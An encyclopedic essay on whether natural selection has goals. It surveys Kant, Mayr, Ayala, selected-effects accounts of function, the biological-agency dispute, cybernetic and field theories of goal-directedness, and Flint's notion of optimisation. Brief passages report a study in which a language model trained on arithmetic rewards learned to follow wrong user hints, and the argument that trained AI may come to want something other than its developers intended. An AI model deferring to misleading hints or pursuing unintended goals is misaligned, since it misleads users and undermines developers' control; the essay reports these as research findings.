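# Whether Evolution Has Goals: Literal, As-If and Metaphorical Readings of the Language of Natural Selection

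## What is said about evolution's goals, and three ways to take it

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable differences between its members cause differences in reproduction. It has no mind, and nobody directs it, but biologists describe it in words normally used for what people want and make. They say that selection "favours" a trait, "designs" a wing or "optimises" an eye. Explaining a thing by the purpose it serves is called teleology, and philosophers have argued about its place in the study of life since antiquity. Plato credited the order of living things to a divine craftsman, while Aristotle put the goal inside the organism. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained, without a craftsman, how organisms come to fit their surroundings so well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*,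 Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether his theory had removed purpose from biology or restored it, and Darwin continued to write of "final causes", the traditional term for purposes.

People still disagree about whether a sentence such as "selection favoured long tails" is literally true, a useful pretence or a figure of speech. The answer is probably not the same for all such sentences, because people attribute goals to several different things.

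### Process, organism and gene

Some of the sentences are about the process. Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, begin by stating that natural selection "has produced diverse vision systems". This can be true without any purpose, just as "rain has produced diverse valleys" can. *Design of a Trichromatic Cone Array* (2010) uses stronger language, describing the light-sensitive proteins of the eye's colour receptors as "shaped to maximize the information they transmit". The sentence doesn't mention what shaped them, but it can only be selection, and "to maximize" implies that selection has an aim. Veit (2021) observes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that popular accounts also name an agent, "mother nature", who chooses the best traits and discards the worst.

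Other sentences are about organisms. Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells away from the nest, and Allen and Bekoff (1995), in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, quote a textbook hypothesis: "Parents remove white eggshells to protect their young". Male long-tailed widowbirds, which are African weaverbirds, grow tail feathers about half a metre long, and it is natural to say that the male wants to attract mates and that the female wants a long-tailed one. Malte Andersson tested the female preference in 1982 by trimming the tails of some males and gluing the feathers to others, and the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, retell the experiment and add that females choose mates in order to maximise their expected number of surviving descendants. The experiment can reveal a preference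 for long tails, which is a state of the nervous system. A wish for descendants is very different, and the experiment has no bearing on it, because a female with no notion of descendants would choose in exactly the same way.

Genes can also be described as having goals. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing bodies, which a seed usually inherits only from its mother) stop the plant from making pollen. A biologist might well say that these genes are "trying to spread", because they usually aren't passed on through pollen, and a plant that makes none can put more into its seeds, which carry them. Most of the plant's other genes do travel in pollen, so this male sterility can hardly be a goal of the plant.

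The philosopher Samir Okasha uses this case in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), a book about agential thinking, Okasha's term for the habit of treating genes, organisms or selection itself as agents with aims and strategies. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha names three biological facts that can support the habit: goal-directed behaviour, flexible response to circumstances, and the possession of adaptations. A widowbird has all three, while a gene has only adaptations. Selection is harder to place, because it did not itself evolve adaptations and people dispute whether it is goal-directed in any sense.

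Okasha accepts much of the talk of goals in evolved organisms but distrusts such talk about the process that produced them. Some writers on AI tend to do the reverse. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) assigns evolution an "objective function", meaning a score by which an optimiser compares candidates, but denies that most of evolution's products, such as plants, are "trying" to achieve anything.

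### Selection as arithmetic

In 1970, the population geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the ways the parents differ (heredity), and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. When all three hold, the make-up of the population tends to change. *The selfish machine*, a post about evolution among AI systems, points out that the conditions don't specify why some members reproduce more than others. Pigeons can meet them because a breeder chooses which birds mate, or because hawks catch some birds more often than others.

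The fitness of a type of organism or gene is its expected reproductive output in a given environment. Because fitness is an expected value, identical twins have the same fitness even if lightning kills one of them. Mean fitness is the average fitness of all members of the population.

Suppose a population of bacteria contains 10,000 of type A, with fitness 1.1, and 990,000 of type B, with fitness 1.0. A makes up 1 per cent. A generation later there are 11,000 A and still 990,000 B. If p is A's share now, its share in the next generation is

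p′ = 1.1p / [1.1p + 1.0(1 − p)]

The denominator is mean fitness. It is the same for B's new share, so it cancels when A's share is divided by B's. That ratio, the odds of A, grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. The odds start at 1/99, so A reaches half the population when 1.1^t = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. A is at only 9 per cent after 24 generations and at about 99 per cent after 96.

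No term in this equation stands for a goal, a preference or the state the population will eventually reach. B's numbers never fall in this version, yet people would still say "selection favoured A".

Chance played no part in the example because the numbers were large. In a finite population, luck in who breeds also changes gene frequencies, which biologists call genetic drift. It matters most when a type is rare. If A begins as a single mutant, and offspring numbers vary randomly around their average (following a Poisson distribution), A's line dies out about 82 per cent of the time despite its 10 per cent advantage, but nobody describes this as drift favouring B.

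Much of the goal talk about organisms rests on two further terms, inclusive fitness and adaptation. Inclusive fitness, which William Hamilton introduced in 1964, counts an organism's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. A bird that gives up one chick of its own so that a full sibling can raise three more changes its inclusive fitness by −1 + ½ × 3 = +½. An adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favoured earlier versions of it for some effect. The philosopher Elliott Sober's definition, which Allen and Bekoff describe as widely accepted among biologists, is that a trait is an adaptation for a task if members of the population have it now because it gave their ancestors an advantage by performing that task. Noses hold up spectacles but are not an adaptation for doing so, because holding up spectacles did not help our ancestors leave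 more children.

### Literal, as-if and metaphorical

On the literal reading, sentences that attribute goals to evolution can be true as they stand, in a sense of "goal" that doesn't require a mind. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain what makes such sentences true or false. The best evidence for it would be a definition of "goal", fixed in advance, that fits natural selection but not a stone rolling downhill. The reading would be weaker if every definition broad enough to include selection also included the stone, or if populations kept settling somewhere other than the supposed goal.

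Whether natural selection counts as an optimiser depends on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities using an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its human designer did the searching. Natural selection would seem to fail this definition too, since a population contains no explicit representation of fitness. They concede in a footnote that their comparison with evolution is an "evocative analogy", and to some extent an existence proof.

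One can also make a sentence literal simply by redefining its words. Richard Dawkins, whose book *The Selfish Gene* (1976) made gene talk famous, did this in *In defence of selfish genes* (1981), his reply to the philosopher Mary Midgley. He argued that "selfish" had a behaviouristic definition and that no sensible person would credit genes with feelings. This is reasonable, but readers can then infer from "selfish" only what the definition includes.

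The more modest as-if reading holds that something has no goal in the full sense, but that treating it as if it had one captures a real pattern or yields predictions. In *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, Heras and Laughlin (2026) ask how an eye should divide fixed resources between its optics and its photoreceptors, as a camera builder might, though no insect plans the division. They calculate which split gives the most information for the volume used and compare it with real eyes. The most efficient split gives photoreceptors a large share, and in the compound eyes of day-active insects they do take up 40–80 per cent of the volume. The amount of energy photoreceptors use is poorly known, so Heras and Laughlin had to model a range of values, which makes agreement somewhat easier to find.

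Gardner (2019) defends the practice more generally. People are good at solving problems about agents with goals, so biologists who think of organisms in that way notice patterns and anticipate effects that they would otherwise miss. This is partly a claim about biologists, and the as-if reading is more than advice on how to think only if its predictions are correct in cases where a description without goals would have given the wrong answer or none. It would count against the reading if organisms regularly missed the supposed optimum, or if researchers picked the goal after seeing the result.

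On the metaphorical reading, the sentence is a figure of speech that a causal description can replace without loss. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that people who hold this view typically think biology would be essentially unchanged if it stopped talking about goals. Dawkins gives a causal description without mentioning goals in Edge's *A Survival Machine*, where he says that the world is full of genes with an unbroken line of successful ancestors because the unsuccessful ones are no longer here.

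We can test the metaphorical reading by trying to restate goal language without mentioning goals. "Selection favoured A" can easily be restated as "A left 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that B left". "Selection optimised the eye" is harder to restate because "optimised" also implies that the eye is close to the best available, and a translation has to keep that claim, which may be false. If goal language let us identify patterns that we could not identify with any manageable causal description, that would be evidence against treating it as mere metaphor.

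One person can use all three readings without contradiction, applying the literal reading to the widowbird's taste in tails, the as-if reading to the fly's eye, and the metaphorical reading to mother nature.

### The standard worries about purpose

The biologist Ernst Mayr listed four reasons why talk of goals in biology makes people uneasy, and Allen and Bekoff added a fifth. Few biologists now worry about vitalism, the belief in a special life force, and the supposed conflict with mechanistic explanation follows largely from the other complaints. The worries about backward causation, a hidden mind and untestability still have some force.

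"The eye evolved in order to see" appears to explain the eye by something that came later, and causes do not come after their effects. The history of selection solves this problem for traits. Ancestors with slightly better light-sensitive patches left more offspring, so past seeing explains present eyes. It is less clear that this solution works for natural selection itself, which did not arise through earlier selection. Anyone who claims that selection was heading towards the eye needs a different solution.

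The worry about a hidden mind starts from cases like a stone on a desk, which is a paperweight only because somebody put it there to hold down papers. Some philosophers think all purpose is like this, in which case purpose in nature either requires a designer or is a manner of speaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed in 1943 that purpose is instead control by feedback, of the kind that keeps a warm-blooded animal's temperature steady. Colin Pittendrigh's 1958 term "teleonomic" refers to such mindless goal-directedness in organisms. A population under selection has no obvious feedback control of this kind.

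Only some claims of purpose are untestable. Brown hares rear up on their hind legs when a fox approaches. They might do it to keep watch on the fox, or to deter pursuit by showing the fox that they have seen it. The two hypotheses make different predictions, and a 1993 study by the zoologist Anthony Holley, which Allen and Bekoff cite, supported the signalling hypothesis. Allen and Bekoff also cite the biologist Marian Dawkins's warning that one can tell a convincing story about the benefits of bats' echolocation without any facts about reproductive success.

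Claims that evolution optimised something are easier to challenge with evidence. For example, the parameters of living systems vary a great deal, which seems wrong if evolution tuned them. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) models a retina of 1,141 receptors and finds that a regular lattice gathers more information per cell than any random arrangement, but only slightly more. A disordered human retina can therefore be close to optimal. The theory can still be tested, because it does not allow disorder in every eye. In a compound eye, the spacing of the receptors fixes the size of each lens, so disorder would blur the image badly, and insect eyes are in fact nearly crystalline. The theory covers only eyes, though, and being near an optimum does not settle whether the process that built them had the optimum as a goal.

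### Goals that somebody wrote down

In computer simulations, the objective is explicit because a person wrote it into the code. Tiwary and colleagues ran artificial evolution on virtual animals that began with one eye containing one photoreceptor. When they scored the animals on crossing a maze quickly without collisions, the population evolved seven small eyes of four photoreceptors each, spread around the body. When they scored them on telling food from poison, it evolved two forward-facing eyes of 225 photoreceptors each. The code records what those eyes were for, whereas no such record exists for wild insects.

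Training a neural network also starts from a written objective. A network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The objective is the loss function, a number that the network's builders set up the training to reduce, such as the average error of its predictions. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)² and the single parameter w starts at 0, the slope there is −6. A downhill step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 0.6, the next moves it to 1.08, and so on towards 3. Training a large network involves calculating slopes for billions of parameters at once, whereas nothing in the population of A and B calculates a slope.

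Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more probable, is more like the case of the bacteria. Soubki and colleagues show that during this training, the average level of a trait in a language model's outputs changes according to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for evolving populations. As long as each output's trait score stays the same, the change equals the covariance between that score and the factor by which training multiplies the output's probability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related formula from population genetics, the replicator equation, to predict gains in reward, and compares the predictions with 318 training runs. The same mathematics applies whether or not there is a written goal, so it can't be used to establish that a process has one.

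Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers to arithmetic questions, but put a user's hint in each prompt. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The reward contained no term for following hints, but training favoured it in the same sense that selection favoured A.

People who argue about AI training borrow the language of evolution's goals because human evolution is, as a character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* says, "our only example" of an outer optimisation loop producing a general intelligence. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evolution optimised humans purely for reproduction but produced people who are happy to use condoms, so developers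 should expect no more success in training AI systems to want what the developers intend.

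## How biologists kept purpose in organisms while denying it to evolution

Most biologists who have written about purpose accept goals in organisms and reject them in evolution. On this view, a swallow flying south has a goal, but the process that produced swallows did not aim to produce them. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes the position as an attempt to keep the valid forms of teleology while rejecting the invalid ones. Its defenders need an account of goals that covers the swallow, even though it may not know why it is flying south, without also covering evolution. The earliest serious attempt at such an account predates the theory of natural selection.

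### Kant's tree

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) contains the first worked-out as-if view of purpose in living things. Kant compared a tree with a watch. The parts of both are there because of what they do for the whole, but the wheels of a watch don't make one another, whereas the leaves of a tree feed the trunk and roots, which in turn grow and sustain the leaves. Kant used the term "natural purpose" for a thing whose parts exist for the whole and also produce and maintain one another. He thought only organisms qualified.

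According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, Kant believed that people cannot understand how an organism is possible unless they think of it as designed. He thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention had arranged. But he did not conclude that the grass was designed. He argued that the difficulty comes from the human mind, which can understand things only by bringing them under concepts, and that a different kind of intellect might see how grass arises without purpose. He therefore treated purpose as a rule for investigating organisms ("regulative", in his vocabulary) and not as a fact about nature ("constitutive"). A biologist who follows the rule asks what a leaf is for, pushes mechanical explanation as far as possible, and makes no claim about a designer.

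Modern biologists who use as-if reasoning can drop it when they find a better method. Kant thought that human beings had no such choice, which is why Teufel (2025), in *Kant and Teleology*, distinguishes him from people who regard purpose as a useful fiction. It is also hard to say in what respect we should treat a tree as an artefact, as Kant's rule requires, while denying that it is one. The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg answers that we hold the tree to standards without supposing that anyone set them, so a leaf can be as it should be or fail to be. Andrea Gambarotto thinks the notion of a natural purpose is incoherent because Kant never managed to separate purpose from intention.

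Kant relied less on purpose outside the organism. He saw no need for it to explain why rivers leave fertile soil where plants can use it, and he tentatively accepted that higher species had developed from lower ones by natural law, provided the process began with living matter. But he allowed people to think of nature as a whole as a system of purposes, with human beings as moral agents at the top. The twentieth-century biologists who kept purpose in organisms did not use this last idea.

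Historians disagree about how much Kant's ideas influenced working biologists. Timothy Lenoir argued in 1980 that they did much to shape German biology in the 1790s. Robert Richards (2000) and John Zammito (2012) challenged that account. Richards argued that Kant and the anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach had misunderstood each other. Blumenbach believed in a real formative drive in embryos, while Kant took the idea as a rule for inquiry. If Richards is right, at least one leading biologist treated purpose as a fact about organisms from the start.

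### A new word and a program

Darwin supplied much of the explanation that Kant had thought nobody would ever give, but biologists remained unsure whether they could use the language of purpose. Some were willing to write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. Colin Pittendrigh mocked this caution in 1958 when he introduced "teleonomic", a word not meant to imply that the end was a cause. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, quotes the proposal and doubts that a new word would settle much, since its users would still have to explain what they meant. Its users later defined it in different ways.

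Ernst Mayr's definition became the best known. In 1961 he pointed out that people had applied "teleology" both to the building up of genetic programs over the history of life and to the running of a program during one organism's lifetime, and he counted only the second as goal-directed. His example was a warbler that left Mayr's summer home in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. Selection among the bird's ancestors had built a program that responded to shortening days, and a mass of cold air that night triggered the bird's departure.

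Mayr developed the analysis in 1974 and gave it its mature form in 1992. A teleonomic process stops when it reaches its end point, as a salmon's journey stops at its home stream. A program that existed before the process began guides it there. This explanation doesn't require backward causation, because the program is in the salmon before the journey starts. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had equated feedback with purpose, but Mayr thought feedback made such processes more precise and did not make them goal-directed.

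He sorted the things that people call teleological into several classes:

- Teleomatic processes reach an end simply through physical law. A stone dropped into a well stops at the bottom.
- Teleonomic processes follow a program, as when a bacterium swims towards more oxygen or an embryo develops.
- Purposive behaviour comes from an animal's mental representation of what it is after. Mayr thought this common in mammals and birds. Scrub jays are a good candidate, because they put off hiding food while other birds are watching.
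- Adapted features are structures, such as the heart or a stag's antlers. Antlers don't go anywhere, so one can sensibly ask what they are for but not what their goal is.

Under a further heading, "cosmic teleology", Mayr rejected the belief that the world as a whole, including evolution, is progressing towards some end. In his view, selection preserves what has already worked and is not directed at future goals. A population contains no program for what its descendants will become.

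Ayala describes an experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* that helps show how selection can build something very improbable without such a program. The original cells need the amino acid histidine in their food, and the antibiotic streptomycin kills them. About one cell in 100 million mutates to resist the drug, and about four in 100 million mutate to live without histidine, so both mutations would occur together in only about four cells in 10¹⁶. But in a culture of two or three billion cells, twenty or thirty will survive a dose of streptomycin, and within hours their descendants number in the billions. When the experimenter moves these to a plate with streptomycin and no histidine, about a hundred of them grow. Resistance to the drug did not help the cells live without histidine. The experimenter chose the conditions to produce the double mutant, but nobody chooses conditions for such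 a purpose in the wild.

The weak point in Mayr's account is the idea of a program, which Okasha considers a metaphor at best. Genes matter in all the processes Mayr had in mind, but environmental conditions often determine which genes a cell uses and when, so the genome reacts to its surroundings more than a fixed set of instructions would. Mayr allowed for "open" programs, which learning can modify, as well as "closed" ones. Open programs help account for a bird that learns, but they are still supposed to start the process, and often something in the environment does. Mayr's definition is also too broad. As the philosopher Ernest Nagel objected, the knee-jerk reflex follows a program, but hardly anyone would call it goal-directed.

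Okasha thinks it more promising to replace the program with an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. This works well for the jay but less well for a tadpole, because something in its genome would have to represent a frog. If migration, wound repair and metamorphosis turn out to share no such inner state, perhaps all they have in common is that they remind us of someone trying to do something. Psychologists have found that people readily see purpose, even where there is none. The *Portia* spider, for example, makes detours to reach its prey as if it had planned the route, but experiments show that it steers by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. So biologists widely accept that organisms have goals, but they do not agree on what makes this true.

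### What hearts are for

Purpose is easier to defend in the parts of organisms than in evolution, because one can ask why the parts exist. By Ayala's test, a feature has a purpose if it is useful to the organism and its usefulness explains why it is there. The peacock's display meets this test because it helped peacocks find mates. Resting has no purpose for a pendulum, since usefulness doesn't explain why it comes to rest.

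Ayala argued that biology cannot do without explanations that appeal to purpose. Someone who wants to avoid purpose can restate "gills are for respiration" as the claim that fish respire in water containing oxygen and would not do so without gills. Ayala replied that this leaves out the important fact that gills came to exist because they served for respiration. But he conceded that one can always put this fact into causal language too, so "indispensable" is too strong a word for the vocabulary of purpose. Biologists need to ask what gills are for, and they need the history of selection to answer, but they could give the answer without mentioning purposes.

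Ayala was less strict than Mayr about evolution itself. He was willing to call natural selection teleological because it increases reproductive efficiency and produces organs that have ends. He denied that it tends towards any particular kind of organism, and noted that most past species went extinct without descendants. But selection seems to fail his own test of usefulness, since it takes place wherever heritable differences affect reproduction, not because it is useful to something. Greater reproductive efficiency is a regular result of selection, but if that were enough to make it a goal, the stone in the well would have a goal too.

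In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a general formula close to Ayala's test. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Karen Neander and others then explained the "because" in terms of natural selection. On their selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect that selection favoured it for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but ancestral hearts helped their owners reproduce by pumping. "The heart is for pumping" is therefore literally true, and its truth depends on history, not on anyone's intentions. The account also allows for malfunction, since a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping.

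One difficulty is that a heart formed by accident, identical to a normal one down to the last molecule, would have no function, because it would have no ancestors. Many people find this hard to believe, though Neander accepted it. The account also relies on natural selection as the source of adaptation, and Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, considers what happens to the account if causes inside the organism also help explain adaptation.

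A behaviour's goal can differ from its function. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial lights could show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, so Wright called constant light the goal. He took the function to be a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the real benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but Wright's distinction still holds, since an animal can pursue one thing because doing so brought its ancestors something else.

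### The dispute over agency

Some biologists and philosophers have recently argued that the older position underestimates organisms. Peter Corning and others revived Pittendrigh's term "teleonomy" in a 2023 collection, *Evolution "On Purpose": Teleonomy in Living Systems*, but "agency" is now the more common word. The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh defined agency in 2022 as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. Their definition is close to Kant's description of a tree, but they present it as fact. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that there is no life without agency. Noble and Noble (2017), in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, see no need to avoid even the word "teleology", because they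 think researchers can identify an organism's goals by observation and test for them physiologically.

In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne reply that the idea adds nothing testable. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the other depends on mental representation, which perhaps very few animals have. They see no third kind that yeast, ferns and mammals share. They also think that observation isn't enough to reveal a goal. Animals move reliably towards death from many starting points, but nobody supposes that death is their goal. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that finding out whether this is adaptive requires counting offspring, and that calling the males agents doesn't help.

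DiFrisco and Gawne apply the same reasoning to wounds. Researchers can interfere with the signals that control inflammation and cell division and see whether a wound still heals, but they cannot remove the organism's agency and leave the rest in place. Some insects lay eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking the shiny surface for water. This looks like the pursuit of a goal that conflicts with reproduction. DiFrisco and Gawne explain it by past selection for responding to a cue that used to be reliable.

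The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. Ball sees agency as a phenomenon that needs a mechanistic explanation and was never meant to replace one. One could equally ask what "photosynthesis" explains that light absorption and electron transfer do not, but no biologist would give up the word. Ball also argues that adaptation explains less than DiFrisco and Gawne suppose. We can learn from it that foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn or whether a fox with young to look after will bother with the chase.

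Ball successfully defends a weaker claim than the one DiFrisco and Gawne attack. They object to agency as something that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain, and Ball agrees that some writers have gone too far in claiming this. If agency is a name for what evolved mechanisms do, it is compatible with both kinds of explanation. To be worth using, the name should then lead to discoveries, as "photosynthesis" did, but it hasn't yet. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay sympathetic to agency, concedes that no proper theory of it exists. Okasha remarks there that the word often seems to be "a fancy synonym" for flexible behaviour, which biologists have always recognised. Sultan answers that her version involves no conscious desire and is a testable hypothesis.

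Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a rough test for which things are candidates for having goals. A thing is a candidate if it could maintain itself and reproduce when placed at random in its normal surroundings. Most organisms pass, as do whole hives of honey bees. A human gene fails, because a cell will copy it only if it sits in the right place among the cell's machinery. But autonomous retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that code for the proteins that copy them to new places in the genome, pass within the cell. Bourrat and Barron treat the usefulness of talking about goals as a separate question. Such talk can shorten an explanation and suggest hypotheses, but it can also hide details that matter. The test does not obviously apply to natural selection, because natural selection is a process and not something that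 could maintain itself in new surroundings.

Ball, like DiFrisco and Gawne, attributes goals to organisms and not to the process that produced them. But what organisms do can affect how they evolve. If some animals start eating a new plant, the new diet can change which of their traits selection favours, and so how the population later evolves. Biologists have discussed this effect, sometimes called behavioural drive, since the nineteenth century. The animals' goals influence evolution, but this doesn't mean evolution has a goal, because the animals were only looking for food.

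## The literal view: natural selection as a goal-directed process

A few authors hold that natural selection is itself goal-directed, in the same sense as a homing torpedo. They agree with Mayr that nothing plans the course of evolution. But they define goal-directedness by a thing's behavior and surroundings, so a goal-directed thing need not have a mind or contain a program.

### Torpedoes, kidneys and marbles

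This way of defining purpose came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was unsuccessful, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and a goal.

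Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, applied the word "teleological" only to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The object receives signals from the goal while it acts, and adjusts its behaviour according to how far it still is from the goal. A torpedo that steers by the noise of a ship qualifies. A clock doesn't, because its movement isn't heading for any final state, even though somebody made it for a purpose. A striking snake doesn't either, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. The goal can move, as when a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

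Some kinds of selection look rather like this. Suppose that on some island the birds with beaks 10 mm deep leave the most offspring, and that fitness falls away on either side. In a standard simple model, the average beak then closes a fixed fraction of the gap each generation:

z′ = z + k(θ − z)

Here z is the average depth, θ is the best depth, and k depends on the strength of selection and on how much of the variation is heritable. If θ is 10 mm and k is 0.1, a population that averages 9 mm moves to 9.1 and then to 9.19, while one that averages 11 mm moves down to 10.9. The correction shrinks as the error shrinks, as it does in a torpedo. But the average shifts because birds with unsuitable beaks leave fewer young, and no part of the population receives a signal from the 10 mm mark. When one type of bacterium always grows 10 per cent faster than another, the equation doesn't even have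 an error term.

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a definition of goal-directedness that would cover people, simple organisms and machines. Sommerhoff's central idea was that one earlier event can change both the circumstances and the response to them, in ways that match. If an aircraft tracked by an automatic gun had been further north a moment ago, the aircraft and the gun's aim would both be further north now, and the shell would still hit. Something similar can happen over many generations. If winters had become colder, a species of mammal would have needed thicker fur, and selection would have tended to thicken it.

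Ernest Nagel drew on this work in 1977 and named two signs of goal-directed behaviour. Such behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system makes up for disturbances along the way. Nagel's example was the water in a mammal's blood. The kidneys remove water, the muscles release it, and the two rates change so that the blood stays near 90 per cent water whether the animal drinks or sweats.

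A marble in a bowl behaves in the same way. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it returns there if someone flicks it. Nagel didn't want a definition that covered nearly every process in nature, so he also required that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. The governor on a steam engine has weighted arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If an engineer disconnects it, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so only the machine's construction links the two. In the bowl, gravity fixes the force on the marble at every position, so force and position aren't independent.

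In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tried several versions of this condition and found that none of them works. A pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature has two independent variables but no goal. A steel pendulum above a magnet has two independent restoring forces, and it has no goal either. Nagel's last version requires that the balance of forces depend on how the system is put together, but a marble in a bowl meets that requirement, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance. Bedau concluded that a purely descriptive definition was bound to fail, and that goals have something to do with what is good. If so, natural selection is a poor candidate for having goals, since it is hard to see what could be good or bad for it.

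Patrick Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel, too, left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others has an objective basis. People once classed falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed, and stopped doing so when physics improved.

### A lineage in its field

The biologist Daniel McShea counts the marble as goal-directed. He has argued since 2012 that all known goal-directed systems share one physical arrangement, in which a small entity moves or changes inside a much larger structure that steers it. He calls the larger structure a field.

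A bacterium swimming towards food is the simplest case of a goal-directed process. It tends to move up a gradient, from lower to higher concentrations of food. McShea and Babcock (2024) point out in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that it goes off course all the time, partly because its swimming apparatus is imperfect. It can recover because there is still a gradient wherever it ends up, and this ability is called persistence. It can also enter the gradient at any point and start climbing, which is called plasticity. The gradient is already there, so the future doesn't have to act on the present.

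Rosenblueth and colleagues would locate the source of the torpedo's direction in a loop through its own sensors and steering. McShea locates it outside the torpedo, in the sound spreading from the ship, because the torpedo's electronics contain no information about where the ship is. McShea and Babcock make the same point about a dung beetle, which has to roll its ball straight away from the dung pile before other beetles steal it. The beetle keeps a straight line over rough ground by using the Milky Way as a reference. Its nervous system is necessary, but could not keep it on course without the stars.

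The field must leave the entity free enough to stray but be strong enough to bring it back. In *Teleology*, a summary of the theory, McShea observes that an entity that never strayed could never show persistence.

McShea applies this to evolution by replacing the bacterium with a lineage and the food gradient with the lineage's surroundings. The "ecological field" consists of everything physical that affects which variants reproduce more, such as predators, food and wind. It has to cover a larger area than the population and stay stable for a long time relative to how fast the lineage changes. Mutation and chance push the lineage about, while selection keeps moving it in the direction its surroundings favour.

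McShea's main example is a rail, a ground-feeding bird, that flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra. The island probably had no predators, flight carried the risk of being blown out to sea, and the birds' descendants lost the ability to fly. Then the sea covered the island and they died out. When the island emerged again, the same species recolonised it from Madagascar and again evolved a flightless form. McShea takes this as evidence of both plasticity and persistence. It is better evidence of repeatability, since the second lineage began with the same kind of bird on the same island. Lineages that started out different would be better evidence of plasticity.

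McShea concludes that most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed, such as the growth in body size over the history of life, would count as goal-directed if they really happened. These include some trends with no general advantage behind them. If birds began near the smallest size at which a bird can live, their average size would rise as they diversified because there was more room above than below. McShea counts the lower limit as a field when it has a physical cause. Trends that come from pure chance don't count, nor do those that follow from mathematics alone, such as a rise in variance that starts near zero, since variance can't be negative.

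None of these trends has to reach its goal, or even get far towards it, and the goals are not very specific. A trend towards intelligence could lead to intelligence like an ant's or like an octopus's, just as a person who wants to eat could eat any of several foods. McShea and Babcock are more cautious. They treat behaviour, the development of embryos and conscious intention as the clear cases of goal-directedness, and mention evolutionary trends only in brackets, with a question mark.

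### Optimising systems

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, arrived at a similar definition while trying to clarify what writers on AI mean by "optimisation". Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and continues towards the same set if something disturbs it on the way. Flint doesn't require an explicit objective inside the optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues do, or that one part of the system optimise another. A tree qualifies because it will grow back towards full size even if it is cut off at the base, though one can't identify a part of it as the optimiser.

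Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess of 1 and takes small steps downhill. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. However, every such system can recover only from disturbances up to some limit. Here, overwriting the guess with a small negative number sends the program to −1.414, the other place where the function is zero.

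The definition excludes a set of rolling billiard balls, because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. It includes a ball in a valley, which Flint accepts on the ground that optimisation comes in degrees. The ball can recover from a change of position or speed, but a barrier will stop it. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the whole system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier.

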